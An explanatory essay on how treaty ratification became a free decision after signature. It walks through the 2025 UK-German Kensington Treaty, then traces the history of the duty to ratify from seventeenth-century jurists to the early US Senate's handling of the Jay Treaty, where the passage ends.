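# How Treaty Ratification Became a Free Decision After Signature, and How Signature Ad Referendum Defers Commitment

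## Full powers, signature and ratification: what each step does

Ratification is the act by which a state, after its representatives have signed a treaty, declares to the other parties that the treaty binds it. Formal treaties between two countries are often signed first and ratified months or even years later, and a government that has signed may still decide against ratifying. Until the late eighteenth century, lawyers and diplomats generally held that a ruler had to ratify what an envoy had signed, provided the envoy had kept within the authority the ruler had given. By 1914 ratification had become a second decision, and a state could refuse to ratify.

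Signature and ratification are two of the steps in making a treaty, and each step has a different effect. A standard guide to these steps is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966). The Commission is a body of lawyers that the United Nations set up to codify international law, and its draft became, with changes, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. By "treaty" the Commission meant any written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title.

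A recent treaty between Britain and Germany went through the full sequence. The Treaty on Friendship and Bilateral Cooperation is usually called the Kensington Treaty, after the part of London where the two governments signed it on 17 July 2025. Its thirty articles cover subjects from defence to school exchanges. It took effect on 8 October 2026, nearly fifteen months after signature.

### Who speaks for the state

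The process started with the *Joint declaration on deepening and enhancing UK-Germany relations* (Bundesregierung, 2024), in which the German and British governments undertook to negotiate a treaty and sign it by early 2025. Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked their foreign ministries to draft the treaty. But Scholz's government collapsed before the text was ready, according to PoliticsHome's *To upgrade the UK-German relationship, we need ambitious parliamentary links*, and his successor, Friedrich Merz, took over the project.

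People who negotiate for a state traditionally prove that they represent it with a document called full powers, in which the state authorises a named person to negotiate or sign a treaty. An envoy who holds full powers is called a plenipotentiary. The document states what the envoy may do on the state's behalf. It does not contain the envoy's instructions, which are the government's orders about what to accept and what to resist and are usually secret. An envoy can therefore sign something that the full powers cover but the instructions forbid, and the other side may have no way of knowing.

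The International Law Commission treated full powers as negotiators' basic safeguard that their counterparts have authority to represent their states. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act in making a treaty without them. An ambassador can agree a text with the host government but needs full powers to commit the state to it. States can also choose to skip full powers, and usually do in less formal agreements. The Kensington Treaty required none because Starmer, Merz and their foreign ministers, David Lammy and Johann Wadephul, signed it.

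If someone signs without any authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. Such cases are rare. One of the Commission's examples is a 1951 convention on the naming of cheeses, concluded at Stresa. A single delegate signed it for both Norway and Sweden, although it appears that only Norway had authorised him to. The missing authority did no harm because the convention required ratification and was later ratified.

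### Fixing the text

Negotiation of a treaty between two states ends when both accept the same wording. This acceptance settles only what the document contains, and the Commission was firm that it does not express any agreement to be bound.

The wording then has to be made final, a step lawyers call authentication, so that each government knows exactly what it is deciding on. Signature usually does this, but negotiators may instead use their initials or a signature ad referendum, a provisional signature that becomes a full one only once the government confirms it. The four Kensington signatories signed two originals in English and German, with both languages equally authentic. From then on, neither government could change the wording on its own. Article 26 allows the two states to amend the treaty by written agreement, but any amendment must also be ratified.

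Signature can also commit the state if the negotiating states intended it to. In many two-party treaties the parties agree that signature alone is enough, and the same is usually true of exchanges of notes, a simpler kind of agreement that governments make by letter. Britain and Germany instead required ratification. Article 30, the last article in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), brings their treaty into force on the day the two sides exchange their ratification documents.

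The signatures of July 2025 fixed the text of the Kensington Treaty but did not yet oblige Britain or Germany to carry it out. In Article 3, for instance, each country promises to assist the other, including by military means, if someone attacks it. Had an attack come that autumn, they would have owed each other help as members of NATO, but not under the Kensington Treaty. While ratification is pending, international law expects a state that has signed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, which is a much smaller obligation than performing the treaty.

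### Approval at home

Many constitutions give the legislature a say between signature and ratification. Britain and Germany do this very differently.

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the British government may ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons votes against it within 21 sitting days, as UK Parliament's *Laid before the House of Commons* explains. If the Commons does vote against it, a minister can make a statement disagreeing, and the Commons then has another 21 sitting days to consider the treaty. A vote against the treaty in the House of Lords does not prevent ratification if a minister declares that the treaty should go ahead. In exceptional cases, ministers can ratify a treaty without putting it before Parliament.

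Under these rules, the government can ratify a treaty if neither House objects in time. It laid the Kensington Treaty before both Houses on 7 January 2026, a Lords committee reported on it "for information" on 10 February, and the period for objections ended on 12 February. UK Parliament's *Treaty, done at London on 17 July 2025, between the United Kingdom* (2026), the official record of these steps, lists no vote. A month later, the committee's outgoing chair endorsed a witness's description of the system as "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability" (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*, 2026).

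Germany needed a law to approve the treaty of 17 July 2025 because Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, its constitution, requires the Bundestag, the elected chamber, to consent to any treaty that touches on matters of federal legislation. The government gave this reason for introducing its bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025*, 2026). The Bundestag passed the bill on 5 March 2026 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, let it through on 27 March (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025*, 2026).

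The German bill's central provision is a single sentence consenting to the treaty as signed. Because the signatures had already made the wording final, the Bundestag could accept or reject the text but not amend it, and a member who disliked one article could only hope to send the government back to negotiate. Under the bill, the law takes effect the day after its promulgation, while the treaty takes effect under its own Article 30, on a date the government must announce separately in the Federal Law Gazette.

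Journalists and politicians often call a vote like this one ratification. On 6 March, Table.Media's *Friendship treaty with the UK* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had ratified the treaty, but Britain gained no rights against Germany that day. In its commentary on draft article 11, the International Law Commission described ratification under a constitution and ratification between states as "entirely separate procedural acts carried out on two different planes". The constitutional act takes place inside one country and concerns whether the government may go ahead. In the international act, the state tells another state that it accepts the obligation.

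Parliamentary approval and ratification are connected, since a government may lack the constitutional authority to ratify without its legislature's approval. But a parliament may approve a treaty that the government then does not ratify, and a government can ratify some treaties without a parliamentary vote. The Commission also warned that the terms do not correspond exactly from one country's law to another's. It is clearer to call the legislature's consent "parliamentary approval" and to keep "ratification" for the international act.

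### Exchange of ratifications and entry into force

Both legislatures had completed their procedures for the Kensington Treaty by the end of March 2026, but it bound neither country for more than six months afterwards. On 8 October, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, met Merz in Berlin. The two leaders completed the ratification by exchanging the official documents, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026).

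An instrument of ratification is a formal declaration by one state that it accepts the treaty as binding. Signing the instrument does not yet commit the state, because under the Commission's draft article 13 its consent takes effect only when the instruments are exchanged. In a two-party treaty, this means neither state has to commit before the other. Treaties with many parties usually work by deposit instead. Each state hands its instrument to a single government or organisation that looks after the treaty, and its consent takes effect at that moment, even if the other parties only hear of it later.

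A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force. Under Article 30 this happened on the day of the exchange, and the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Deutsch-britischer Freundschaftsvertrag in Kraft* (2026) reported the treaty in force on 8 October. A state can consent to a treaty before it enters into force, because some treaties start to operate only after a fixed interval or once enough states have joined. The Commission therefore distinguished a "contracting State", which has consented to the treaty whether or not it is in force yet, from a "party", which has consented and for which the treaty is in force. Britain and Germany became both on the same day. The remaining steps were mostly paperwork, including Britain's task under Article 29 of registering the treaty with the United Nations.

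By this time the leaders on both sides had changed. In Germany, Scholz had started the negotiations and Merz had signed the treaty. Starmer had signed it for Britain, and Burnham ratified it. The process did not have to start again, because the parties to the treaty are the two states, not their leaders. But the months between signature and ratification did leave time to reconsider, and Table.Media had warned in March that British domestic politics could threaten the treaty. If Burnham had declined to ratify, Britain would not have breached the Kensington Treaty, which did not yet bind it.

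### The need to ratify and the duty to ratify

A prime minister's freedom to decline in this way depends on the answers to two questions that older works on treaties often treat as one. The first, on the need for ratification, is whether a treaty binds a state that has signed but not ratified it. The second, on the duty to ratify, is whether a state may refuse to ratify a treaty that its envoy validly signed.

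A state can already owe the other side ratification of a treaty that does not yet bind it, so it is not necessarily free to walk away before ratifying. House sales in England work in much the same way. Once the buyer and seller have exchanged contracts, the seller still owns the house and the buyer cannot yet move in, but the seller is already obliged to transfer the house, and a court can order him to do so if he refuses.

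Suppose that a ruler's envoy, holding proper full powers, signs a treaty that gives up a province. On the view that ratification is both necessary and owed, the province still belongs to the ruler until ratification, and the treaty gives the other side no right to send in troops. But if the ruler refuses to ratify without good reason, the refusal is itself a wrong, and the other side may press for ratification or some kind of redress. If the envoy exceeded the full powers, the ruler has no duty to ratify, because that duty covers only what the envoy had authority to sign. This view can consistently hold that the treaty is not binding before ratification and that the ruler may not refuse to ratify it without good reason.

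If signature alone binds a state, there is no later step to refuse, so the question of a duty to ratify hardly arises. When ratification is necessary, the law could either require the state to ratify or leave it free to refuse.

The International Law Commission moved from whether a sovereign had to ratify a treaty to whether the treaty needed ratification to be binding, without marking the change. In its commentary on draft article 11, it described early ratification as a sovereign's confirmation of the envoy's full powers, which the sovereign had to give if those powers were in order. The same paragraph ends with the opinion, which the Commission thought a natural product of the nineteenth century, that ratification is necessary to make a treaty binding. The Commission did not explain when or how the duty to ratify lapsed, and it cited no treaty or dispute at this point.

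Historians need different evidence to show that a treaty required ratification than to show that its signatories had a duty to ratify. A clause that makes a treaty subject to ratification establishes only the requirement. The wording of the Kensington Treaty, under which the instruments "shall be exchanged as soon as possible", could be read as a promise to ratify, but under the modern rule it only governs how and when states that have decided to ratify do so. Actual refusals are more useful evidence of whether there was a duty, especially when the reasons survive. A ruler who refuses on the ground that the envoy exceeded the full powers still accepts, at least in public, that a valid signature would have created a duty. A government that refuses because it has come to dislike the terms, and hears no complaint of bad faith from the other side, is acting on the rule that signature creates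 no duty to ratify.

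## 1600 to 1780: a ruler's duty to ratify what an envoy signed

Seventeenth-century writers on the law of nations, as international law was then called, mostly borrowed the duty to ratify from private law. A merchant who authorises an agent to buy a ship has to pay for it even if he later regrets the price, and these writers held princes to the same rule. This is the mandate theory, named after *mandatum*, the Roman contract by which one person undertakes to act for another.

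The comparison came easily because treaties were then rulers' personal acts. Haggenmacher (1991) explains in *Some Hints on the European Origins of Legislative Participation* that medieval rulers' treaties were often hard to tell from contracts between private individuals. The modern state fully emerged only in the eighteenth century. As late as 1751, the Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui wrote that only the sovereign makes treaties, in person or through ministers. If a treaty was a ruler's own promise, nobody else had to agree to it, and the main question was whether the envoy had really spoken for the ruler.

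### The envoy as an agent

The rules on diplomatic agents were already old by 1600. Fedele (2020), in *Between private and public law*, traces them to medieval jurists, who found little about diplomacy in Roman law and adapted the rules on private agents. From the twelfth century, rulers gave their negotiators a procuration, the forerunner of full powers, in which the ruler promised to uphold whatever the agent agreed to. The three men who made peace for Emperor Frederick Barbarossa with the rebellious Lombard cities in 1183 carried his written promise to accept whatever they accepted. Envoys also carried a letter of credence, in which the ruler asked the recipient to believe what the envoy said, as the fourteenth-century jurist Bartolus explained, but this letter gave the envoy no power to make a contract.

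Ratification had a narrow use in this body of law, which was to validate the act of a "false" agent, someone who had acted without authority. According to the standard medieval commentary on Roman law, a true agent's act did not need ratification because the principal already had to uphold it. Rulers sometimes ratified treaties made by true agents anyway, to give them publicity or solemnity. But the historian Donald Queller, whom Fedele cites, found few ratifications compared with the number of agreements that plenipotentiaries had negotiated.

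Later lawyers kept the distinction. According to Szymański's (2012) Polish history of ratification, *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego*, they used *sponsio* for an agreement that an official made beyond his authority, and thought it became binding only once the monarch ratified it, expressly or by conduct.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius adopted the agency rules in his influential *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He held that whoever appoints an agent must answer for acts within the agent's public function. The jurist Samuel von Pufendorf took the same position in 1672. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* (1919), an American law article, summarises him as regarding treaties as valid from signature and ratification as superfluous, which would leave the ruler nothing to decide once the envoy had signed.

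Abraham de Wicquefort, a Dutch ambassador, wrote the most important treatise of its time on the ambassador's work (1680–81). He compared an envoy's full powers to the letter of attorney by which a private person appoints someone to act for him. "Ratification is not an essential part of a Treaty", he wrote, in the 1716 English translation that Fedele quotes. He reasoned that both sides make the treaty together and in public, while each issues its ratification on its own. A treaty would therefore stand without ratification if it were certain that nobody would disavow it.

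That certainty was often missing, so Wicquefort thought it useful to ask for ratification as proof of the other side's good faith. He did not consider ratification strictly necessary, but he wrote that "the Law of Nations obliges the Prince to ratify what his Minister has done". This obligation was strongest where the full powers contained no limiting clause.

### Instructions that the other side could not read

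An envoy showed the other side his full powers, a document with a standard formula under which whatever he agreed to would count as if the ruler had agreed to it in person. His secret instructions listed what he was to obtain and how, and the two documents could conflict.

Grotius dealt with this by separating two acts of will. In one, the ruler promises the outside world that he will uphold whatever the agent does in a certain kind of business. In the other, the ruler obliges the agent to follow instructions known only to the two of them. An envoy who ignores those instructions has wronged his ruler, who can take action against him, but the promise to the other side still stands. Cornelius van Bynkershoek, president of the highest court of Holland and Zealand, quotes this passage in order to disagree with it in *Quaestionum Juris Publici Libri Duo*, first published in 1737 and translated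 into English in 1930 (Bynkershoek, 1930).

The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili had reached the same result as Grotius in 1598, because the other prince might otherwise be deceived. The rule also sensibly made the ruler bear the loss when an envoy disobeyed, since the ruler chose the envoy, wrote the orders and could punish disobedience, while the other side could do none of these.

According to Szymański, the only generally recognised ground for refusing to ratify was that the envoy had exceeded his instructions. Under the agency rules, the ruler had consented in advance to whatever the envoy's authority covered, so disliking the terms was not a ground for refusal. "Instructions" could mean the envoy's public full powers or his secret orders. Lawyers agreed that a ruler was released if the envoy exceeded his full powers, but disagreed about whether breaching secret orders had the same effect.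 Grotius released the ruler only if the envoy had exceeded his public authority. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* also attributes to him an exception for secret instructions, but his own words rule that out.

The case they argued over most came from the war between France and Spain for the Kingdom of Naples. Fedele tells it from Francesco Guicciardini's history of Italy, written in the 1530s. Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile gave their son-in-law, Archduke Philip, full powers to make peace with Louis XII of France. Philip and Louis swore to the peace at Blois in April 1503. Louis began to carry it out at once and sent to Spain for the ratification. Ferdinand and Isabella ignored the request for months and then refused, saying that Philip had full powers but should have obeyed his instructions, which were limited. Philip denied having exceeded either. Louis was furious and expelled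 the two Spanish ambassadors at his court.

Gentili and Grotius both thought the Spanish monarchs were bound. Gentili wrote that a prince should speak once, but "these Catholics have two pens, and two tongues". Ferdinand and Isabella argued that the envoy had not really represented them, rather than claiming they were free to refuse. Lack of representation was the only kind of reason for refusal that the mandate theory recognised, and Louis could not check whether their claim was true.

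Wicquefort's view of secret orders has confused later readers. Szymański lists him with Grotius among the supporters of the mandate theory, but a footnote counts him among those who shared Bynkershoek's opposing view. The confusion may go back to Bynkershoek, who quoted Wicquefort on both sides. In the second passage he quoted, Wicquefort writes that an envoy's powers, however full, "always bear some relation to the secret orders bestowed", which may change as affairs do. Bynkershoek took this as an admission that ratification was necessary, but the quoted words do not mention ratification. At most they would help a ruler whose envoy had broken his secret orders, not one whose envoy had obeyed them. Wicquefort also criticised several princes for refusing to ratify.

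### Promises to ratify

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, rulers also commonly wrote the duty into their envoys' full powers, promising to ratify whatever the plenipotentiaries agreed. This promise descended from the medieval promise to uphold an agent's acts. Szymański points to the powers that Queen Anne issued for a treaty with the Dutch in June 1703, and to those that the king of Sardinia signed at Turin in February 1720. Negotiators usually made the full powers part of the treaty itself, as in the Spanish-Portuguese treaty of 1750 and the peace that Britain, France and Spain signed at Paris on 10 February 1763. As late as 1819, the king of Spain still promised to ratify what his envoys agreed.

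Sometimes the envoys themselves promised ratification. On 16 May 1703 Britain and the Dutch Republic concluded a defensive alliance with Portugal at Lisbon. In article 20 the plenipotentiaries promised that their sovereigns would ratify the treaty in due and proper form. A commercial treaty signed in the same city contained a similar article. An envoy could not force his sovereign to ratify, so he was putting his own honour at risk. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* notes that in earlier times negotiators took hostages to ensure ratification, a custom Grotius thought entirely proper.

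These promises to ratify are good evidence of a duty to do so. A ruler who made one and then refused was breaking his own written word, whatever the law of agency required. The promises are poorer evidence for Grotius's and Pufendorf's view that a signed treaty was already complete, since there would then have been little reason to promise anything further. Bynkershoek likewise argued that the frequent promises of ratification proved that a treaty had no practical force without it.

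### How quickly rulers ratified, and when they refused

If rulers had no real choice, ratification should have followed signature quickly. Spain and Portugal signed a boundary treaty in Madrid on 13 January 1750, which Spain ratified on 15 January and Portugal on 26 January. Szymański concludes from dates like these that ratification was close to automatic and in effect a matter of protocol. Treaties could also set a deadline, as in one seventeenth-century league where the king of Great Britain and the Dutch agreed to ratify within four weeks, or sooner if possible.

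The dates of 1750 fit that conclusion, but they also fit others. The Spanish court was in the city where the envoys signed, so the king's ministers could follow the bargaining and settle any doubts before the signing. The Portuguese text had to travel to Lisbon, and thirteen days left little time to reconsider it there. Neither date shows what would have happened if one of the kings had disliked the treaty. Such dates also come from treaty collections, which probably include few treaties that a ruler declined to ratify.

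Rulers did sometimes refuse to ratify. Wicquefort discussed such cases at length, and Bynkershoek declined to judge them one by one because they depended on facts that he did not know and suspected Wicquefort did not know either.

Bynkershoek describes such a dispute between Sweden and the Dutch Republic in 1667. A Swedish ambassador settled an old claim against the States-General, the Republic's governing assembly, for 140,000 imperials. In return he acknowledged that all claims had been met, and gave up Sweden's claim to certain places in Guinea and its right to sail in those waters. Later that year the king of Sweden refused to recognise the agreement because the ambassador had not followed his secret instructions. The Dutch answered, much as Grotius would have, that they had dealt with an envoy who held the king's general powers, that it was not their job to find out his secret orders,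 and that the king was free to proceed against his own ambassador.

Bynkershoek thought fairness favoured the Swedish king, who had never ratified the agreement. But the Dutch prevailed under the fifth section of a new treaty that the two sides made on 28 July 1667. The outcome is weak evidence for either theory, because the parties negotiated a settlement and no court ruled on the point. The king had, however, defended his refusal to ratify by blaming the envoy, as Ferdinand and Isabella had.

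An older refusal does not fit this pattern. In 1459 Florentine ambassadors at Mantua promised Pope Pius II that their city would contribute to a crusade. When the pope reminded the Florentines early the next year, they replied that the ambassadors had held a mandate from the city's chief magistrates, which was normal, but that the pledge was not valid until the city's Great Council ratified it. They said the council rarely refused, but this time the pledge had no chance of passing. Fedele takes the story from the pope's memoirs, which are not a neutral source. Pius called it a disgrace to send ambassadors with a mandate that had no authority. Gentili agreed, and asked how anyone could rely on a mandate if this reasoning were accepted.

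Florence claimed that a body other than the one that had issued the mandate still had to decide, not that its ambassadors had disobeyed anyone. The mandate theory could not adequately address this objection, because it rested on the assumption that whoever gave an envoy his powers could also fulfil the promise he made. That assumption was doubtful for a republic with a council, though safe for an absolute monarch.

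### Bynkershoek and Vattel: ratification necessary, but still owed

In his chapter of 1737, Bynkershoek started, as Grotius had, from the premise that an ambassador is his prince's agent. But he thought the rules for envoys had come to differ from those for private agents. Someone dealing with a merchant's agent can rely on the agent's appointment, but an envoy's full powers usually said only that he was authorised to act, and everyone knew that he also carried private orders. Bynkershoek therefore held that the powers contained a tacit exception for those orders, and that a prince who had not consented to what the envoy did was not bound by it.

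He anticipated the objection that a limit on an agent's authority counts only if it is public. He answered that this was true in the law of agency, but that the customs of nations now treated envoys differently. He made one exception, for the rare case in which the full powers themselves spelled out the terms of the deal. A prince could not then escape the deal by sending contradictory secret orders, because he had publicly consented to its terms.

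From this he drew his main conclusion, that ratification had become necessary. He based it on custom, which he considered the source of most of the law of nations. When the Roman senate told Scipio to make peace with Carthage on whatever terms he thought best, the peace had not needed confirmation. But custom had since changed, and almost all nations now considered an ambassador's treaty valid only once the prince confirmed it. Ratification was also a practical need, because the envoy kept his instructions in his strong box and the other side had no other way to find out whether he had followed them.

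That argument is sometimes taken as the start of a free right to refuse, but Bynkershoek wrote that an upright prince has a duty to approve a treaty if his envoy kept strictly to his instructions. A prince who does not "stands guilty of breach of faith" and exposes his envoy to scorn. He may refuse or postpone his decision if the envoy exceeded his instructions or if the treaty contains matters they did not cover, but Bynkershoek does not list a change of mind as a reason. Szymański's claim that Bynkershoek completely rejected the mandate theory is therefore right about when a treaty becomes binding but wrong about whether a ruler owes ratification.

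Still, Bynkershoek's rule gave rulers much more room than Grotius had. Grotius judged whether an envoy had exceeded his authority by a document that both sides had read, whereas Bynkershoek used one that only the envoy's side had read and included any instructions the prince might send later. The duty to ratify survived in law, but a ruler who wanted to get out of a treaty could say that his envoy had disobeyed, and the other side could not prove otherwise.

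In *The Law of Nations* (1758), which became a handbook for diplomats, the Swiss writer Emer de Vattel started from the mandate theory, under which whatever a plenipotentiary promises within his commission binds the ruler who sent him. But because only force can compel a prince to keep an agreement, Vattel explained, it had become usual to place no trust in a treaty until the prince had ratified it, and until then the agreement was invalid. This also let the prince give his envoy unlimited powers without much danger, since he would see the result before it took effect. Szymański counts Vattel among the supporters of the mandate theory, while Fedele counts him among those who cast doubt on it, and Vattel's text gives some support to both readings.

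Vattel still thought that a prince needed strong and substantial reasons to refuse honourably, and in particular that he should be able to prove that his minister had departed from his instructions. The words "in particular" suggest that Vattel had other reasons in mind, though he did not list them. His next few pages give some idea of what might qualify. He argued that a treaty that would ruin the state is void, because no ruler has the power to make one. His example was the assembly of the French estates at Tours in 1506, which pressed Louis XII to break a treaty with Emperor Maximilian and Archduke Philip, arguing that the king could not give away the property of the crown. A bad bargain alone was not enough, because no treaty would be safe if a party could withdraw whenever it felt hard done by. These remarks concern treaties in general, and Vattel did not say how far they applied to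 one still awaiting ratification.

Bynkershoek allowed a prince to refuse ratification if the envoy had disobeyed his instructions. Vattel also expected the prince to be able to prove the disobedience, which meant disclosing the envoy's secret instructions. But Vattel named no judge who could demand the proof, and the penalty he had in mind was dishonour.

The old principle was still in textbooks in 1789, when the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens wrote that whatever an agent agreed within his full powers ought to bind the state from the moment of signing. He added that public agreements now commonly did not bind until ratified, so as "not to expose a state to the errors of a single person".

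## 1780 to 1802: the American and French assemblies gain a vote on signed treaties

In the last two decades of the eighteenth century, the United States and then France gave assemblies a vote on treaties that envoys had already signed. The mandate theory could not easily accommodate such a vote, because it rested on the ruler's promise to uphold what his envoy signed. An assembly that had neither chosen the envoy nor issued his full powers had made no such promise. Its vote would be pointless if it had to approve whatever the envoy signed within his authority, but if it could refuse, the ruler could no longer promise the other side that ratification would follow.

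An assembly could avoid this problem by helping to write the envoy's instructions, since it would then share the ruler's responsibility for what the envoy did. Hayden (1920) argues in *The Senate and Treaties, 1789-1817* that the United States began in roughly this way. While the president negotiated with the Senate's advice, the country had no better excuse than any other country for refusing to ratify. Once presidents consulted the Senate only after signature, the country needed a right to refuse or amend treaties, because otherwise the Senate's power would be "an empty form".

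### Shared treaty power before 1787

Some European rulers already shared their power over treaties. After Charles XII of Sweden died in 1718, Swedish kings could make peace only with the agreement of the senate, a small council. The diet, Sweden's parliament, also had to consent before Sweden could carry out a peace treaty. Haggenmacher takes this account from Vattel and adds examples from Switzerland. In 1589 the people of Berne stopped their government from ratifying a peace with Savoy that would have virtually abandoned Geneva. Geneva's constitution of 1738 let its citizens approve or reject treaties, and they voted on one with France in 1749 and another with Savoy in 1754.

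Vattel knew that some rulers had to consult a senate or the nation's representatives, but still expected a prince to have strong reasons for refusing ratification. He does not seem to have asked whether a senate also needed strong reasons to refuse.

The delegates who drafted the American Constitution at Philadelphia in 1787 knew Vattel's book well. Benjamin Franklin had received three copies in 1775 and reported that members of Congress constantly used his own copy. Haggenmacher found close parallels to the Constitution's phrase "advice and consent" in the 1579 union of the Dutch provinces, in writings on the Holy Roman Empire and in a 1754 plan for uniting the American colonies. But he found no proof in the delegates' records that they copied any foreign model, and he presents his article as the result of a hurried search.

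Haggenmacher explains the Senate's vote on treaties mostly by domestic politics. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress made treaties itself. When the delegates gave each state an equal voice in the new Senate, it looked like the old Congress's successor, and a drafting committee gave it the power to make treaties. Other delegates feared that such a Senate might act unchecked, especially over territory. The convention therefore moved the power to the president and left the Senate a share, which Haggenmacher calls an "almost fortuitous remainder" of what Congress had held. If he is right, the framers changed the law on ratification more or less by accident while dividing power at home.

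The final text of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate" if two thirds of the senators present agree. It does not specify whether the president should seek the advice before negotiating or only after an envoy has signed.

### The Senate as the president's council

The Senate felt obliged to approve its first treaty, a convention with France on the rights of consuls. Congress had sent Franklin a plan for the convention in 1782. Congress refused to ratify the version he concluded because it departed from the plan, but promised to ratify one that matched the plan and expired after a fixed term. Thomas Jefferson negotiated the replacement in 1788.

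By the time Washington submitted this convention in June 1789, the new Constitution had replaced the government that made the promise. The senators asked John Jay, who was still in charge of foreign affairs, how far the nation's good faith obliged them to ratify it. Jay expected the convention to be "more inconvenient than beneficial to the United States", but he considered ratification indispensable. The Senate consented unanimously two days after receiving his opinion.

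Hayden sees in this the general rule that a nation must ratify a treaty that its envoy signs on its instructions. Jay's reasoning, as Hayden quotes it, is narrower, because it rests on what Congress had promised about this convention. Even so, the senators believed that the country already owed its ratification, so they voted for a treaty that their own adviser thought poor.

Washington wanted to involve the Senate much earlier. He described it as "a council only to the President" and told a group of senators in August 1789 that treaties should be discussed in person. Later that month he went to the Senate chamber with Henry Knox, who handled the government's dealings with Native American nations, to settle the instructions for a negotiation with the Creek nation. He brought seven questions, meant to cover every course the talks might take.

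Senator William Maclay described Washington's visit to the Senate in his diary. Noise from passing carriages drowned out the reading of the papers, and senators asked to hear them again and then to send them to a committee. Washington "started up in a violent fret" and said that this defeated every purpose of his coming. The Senate answered his questions when the discussion resumed, and the negotiators' instructions followed its answers, but Washington never consulted the senators in person again.

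President Washington kept consulting the senators in writing, and they kept promising their consent in advance. In August 1790 the Senate agreed to guarantee whatever new boundary the negotiators settled with the Cherokee nation. When the treaty came back the next year, a Senate committee checked it against the instructions, found one payment above the agreed limit, decided that this did no harm and recommended ratification. In March 1792 the senators approved instructions for trade talks with Spain and resolved that they "will advise and consent" to the ratification of any treaty that followed those instructions.

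This practice followed the mandate theory, but with two principals instead of one. Hayden points out its weakness by asking what the Senate would have done if its majority had changed parties between the promise and the treaty. That never happened while the practice lasted, and later Senates would not have bound themselves in this way.

### Washington's reason for ratification

Washington's *Special Message* of 17 September 1789 dealt with two treaties that Arthur St. Clair, governor of the Western Territory, had signed with Native American nations at Fort Harmar that January. The Senate had advised Washington to "execute and enjoin an observance of" one of them, and he could not tell whether this meant he should ratify it. He wrote that nations generally did not regard an envoy's treaty as final until ratification, "as a check on the mistakes and indiscretions of ministers or commissioners".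 He thought the United States should follow the same practice with Native American nations as with European ones.

The message's reason for requiring ratification is close to the one Martens gave in the same year. The message does not claim that a government may reject a treaty merely because it dislikes the terms. A prince who followed Bynkershoek could also have refused to ratify an envoy's mistakes, at least if the envoy had made them by departing from his instructions.

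A Senate committee replied that treaties with Native American nations had always been complete on signature. The Senate overruled it and, on 22 September, formally consented to the treaty with the Wyandot and several other nations.

The Senate did not do the same for the treaty with the Six Nations, although a committee had found that St. Clair had followed his powers and instructions in both treaties. Someone suggested that this treaty might harm land claims held by Massachusetts and New York, so the Senate postponed the question to its next session and apparently never returned to it. The senators thus withheld consent for a purely domestic reason, even though the negotiator had done nothing wrong. But because they never voted on the treaty, they did not have to defend a right to refuse it.

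### The end of joint instructions

Consulting the Senate in advance required senators to keep secrets. In February 1793 Washington asked his cabinet whether to show them the concessions he might make to the nations northwest of the Ohio River, and it unanimously advised against doing so. Jefferson noted that the British minister, George Hammond, would learn the American position, and that the negotiators would then get nothing better than their minimum terms.

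Washington had also not consulted the Senate about the instructions for a treaty with the Wabash and Illinois nations. Its fourth article guaranteed these nations their land and their right to refuse to sell it, but did not reserve to the United States the exclusive right to buy it. Washington suggested adding that reservation when he ratified, but the Senate asked him to negotiate a new article instead. By then smallpox had killed most of the chiefs who had signed, and in 1794 the Senate rejected the treaty by 21 votes to 4, the first time it had voted one down.

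Hayden connects the refusal with the lack of consultation. The logic is sound, since the senators had approved nothing in advance that could bind them and so were free to refuse. But the lack of consultation did not make them hostile, as the same Senate readily approved four other treaties with Native American nations on which Washington had not consulted it either.

### The Jay Treaty

By the spring of 1794 Britain had seized more than 200 American merchant ships in the West Indies. A few Federalist senators, whose party supported Washington's government, urged him to send a special envoy to London to avoid a war. He chose Jay, who was by then chief justice.

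One of these senators, Rufus King, doubted that the Senate could agree on instructions for Jay. He wrote on 16 April that the president should give the instructions alone and that the treaty should be "subject to the approbation of the Senate". The next day the Federalists defeated a motion asking Washington what Jay was to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, argues that they solved an immediate political problem by giving up a power that the Senate never recovered. No later president felt bound on principle to ask for the Senate's collective views before opening talks.

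Edmund Randolph, Jefferson's successor as secretary of state, thought that a vote after signature could not achieve what King expected. In a letter to Washington on 6 May 1794, he objected that giving Jay the power to conclude a commercial treaty would abridge the Senate's powers. He also argued that once Jay could sign, any "form of expression" that implied less than a promise to ratify would contradict Jay's powers.

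Randolph was reasoning from the old duty to ratify. If the power to conclude a treaty carried a promise to ratify it, the Senate would be obliged to approve terms it had never seen. King's answer was to make the Senate's approval an explicit condition of the agreement, so that Jay's signature would not commit the Senate. Randolph lost the argument. Jay's full powers, dated the same day as the letter, authorised him to conclude one or more treaties on the general commerce between the two countries.

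Jay signed the treaty in London on 19 November 1794. It reached the American government on 7 March 1795, a few days after Congress had adjourned, so Washington called the Senate into special session. In his *Special Message* of 8 June 1795, Washington asked the senators whether they would consent that the treaty "be made", which implied that Jay's signature had not made the treaty.

Few senators liked the treaty. According to *Jay Treaty*, an article from the museum at Mount Vernon, most objected above all to article 12, which opened the British West Indies only to American ships of seventy tons or less. Alexander Hamilton, who had helped to draft Jay's instructions as treasury secretary, also disliked the commercial terms, and before the session began he was recommending consent with a condition. The condition therefore came from the treaty's supporters. On 17 June a senator, probably King,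 moved to consent if the two countries added an article suspending the part of article 12 that covered the West Indian trade, and to recommend further talks on that trade.

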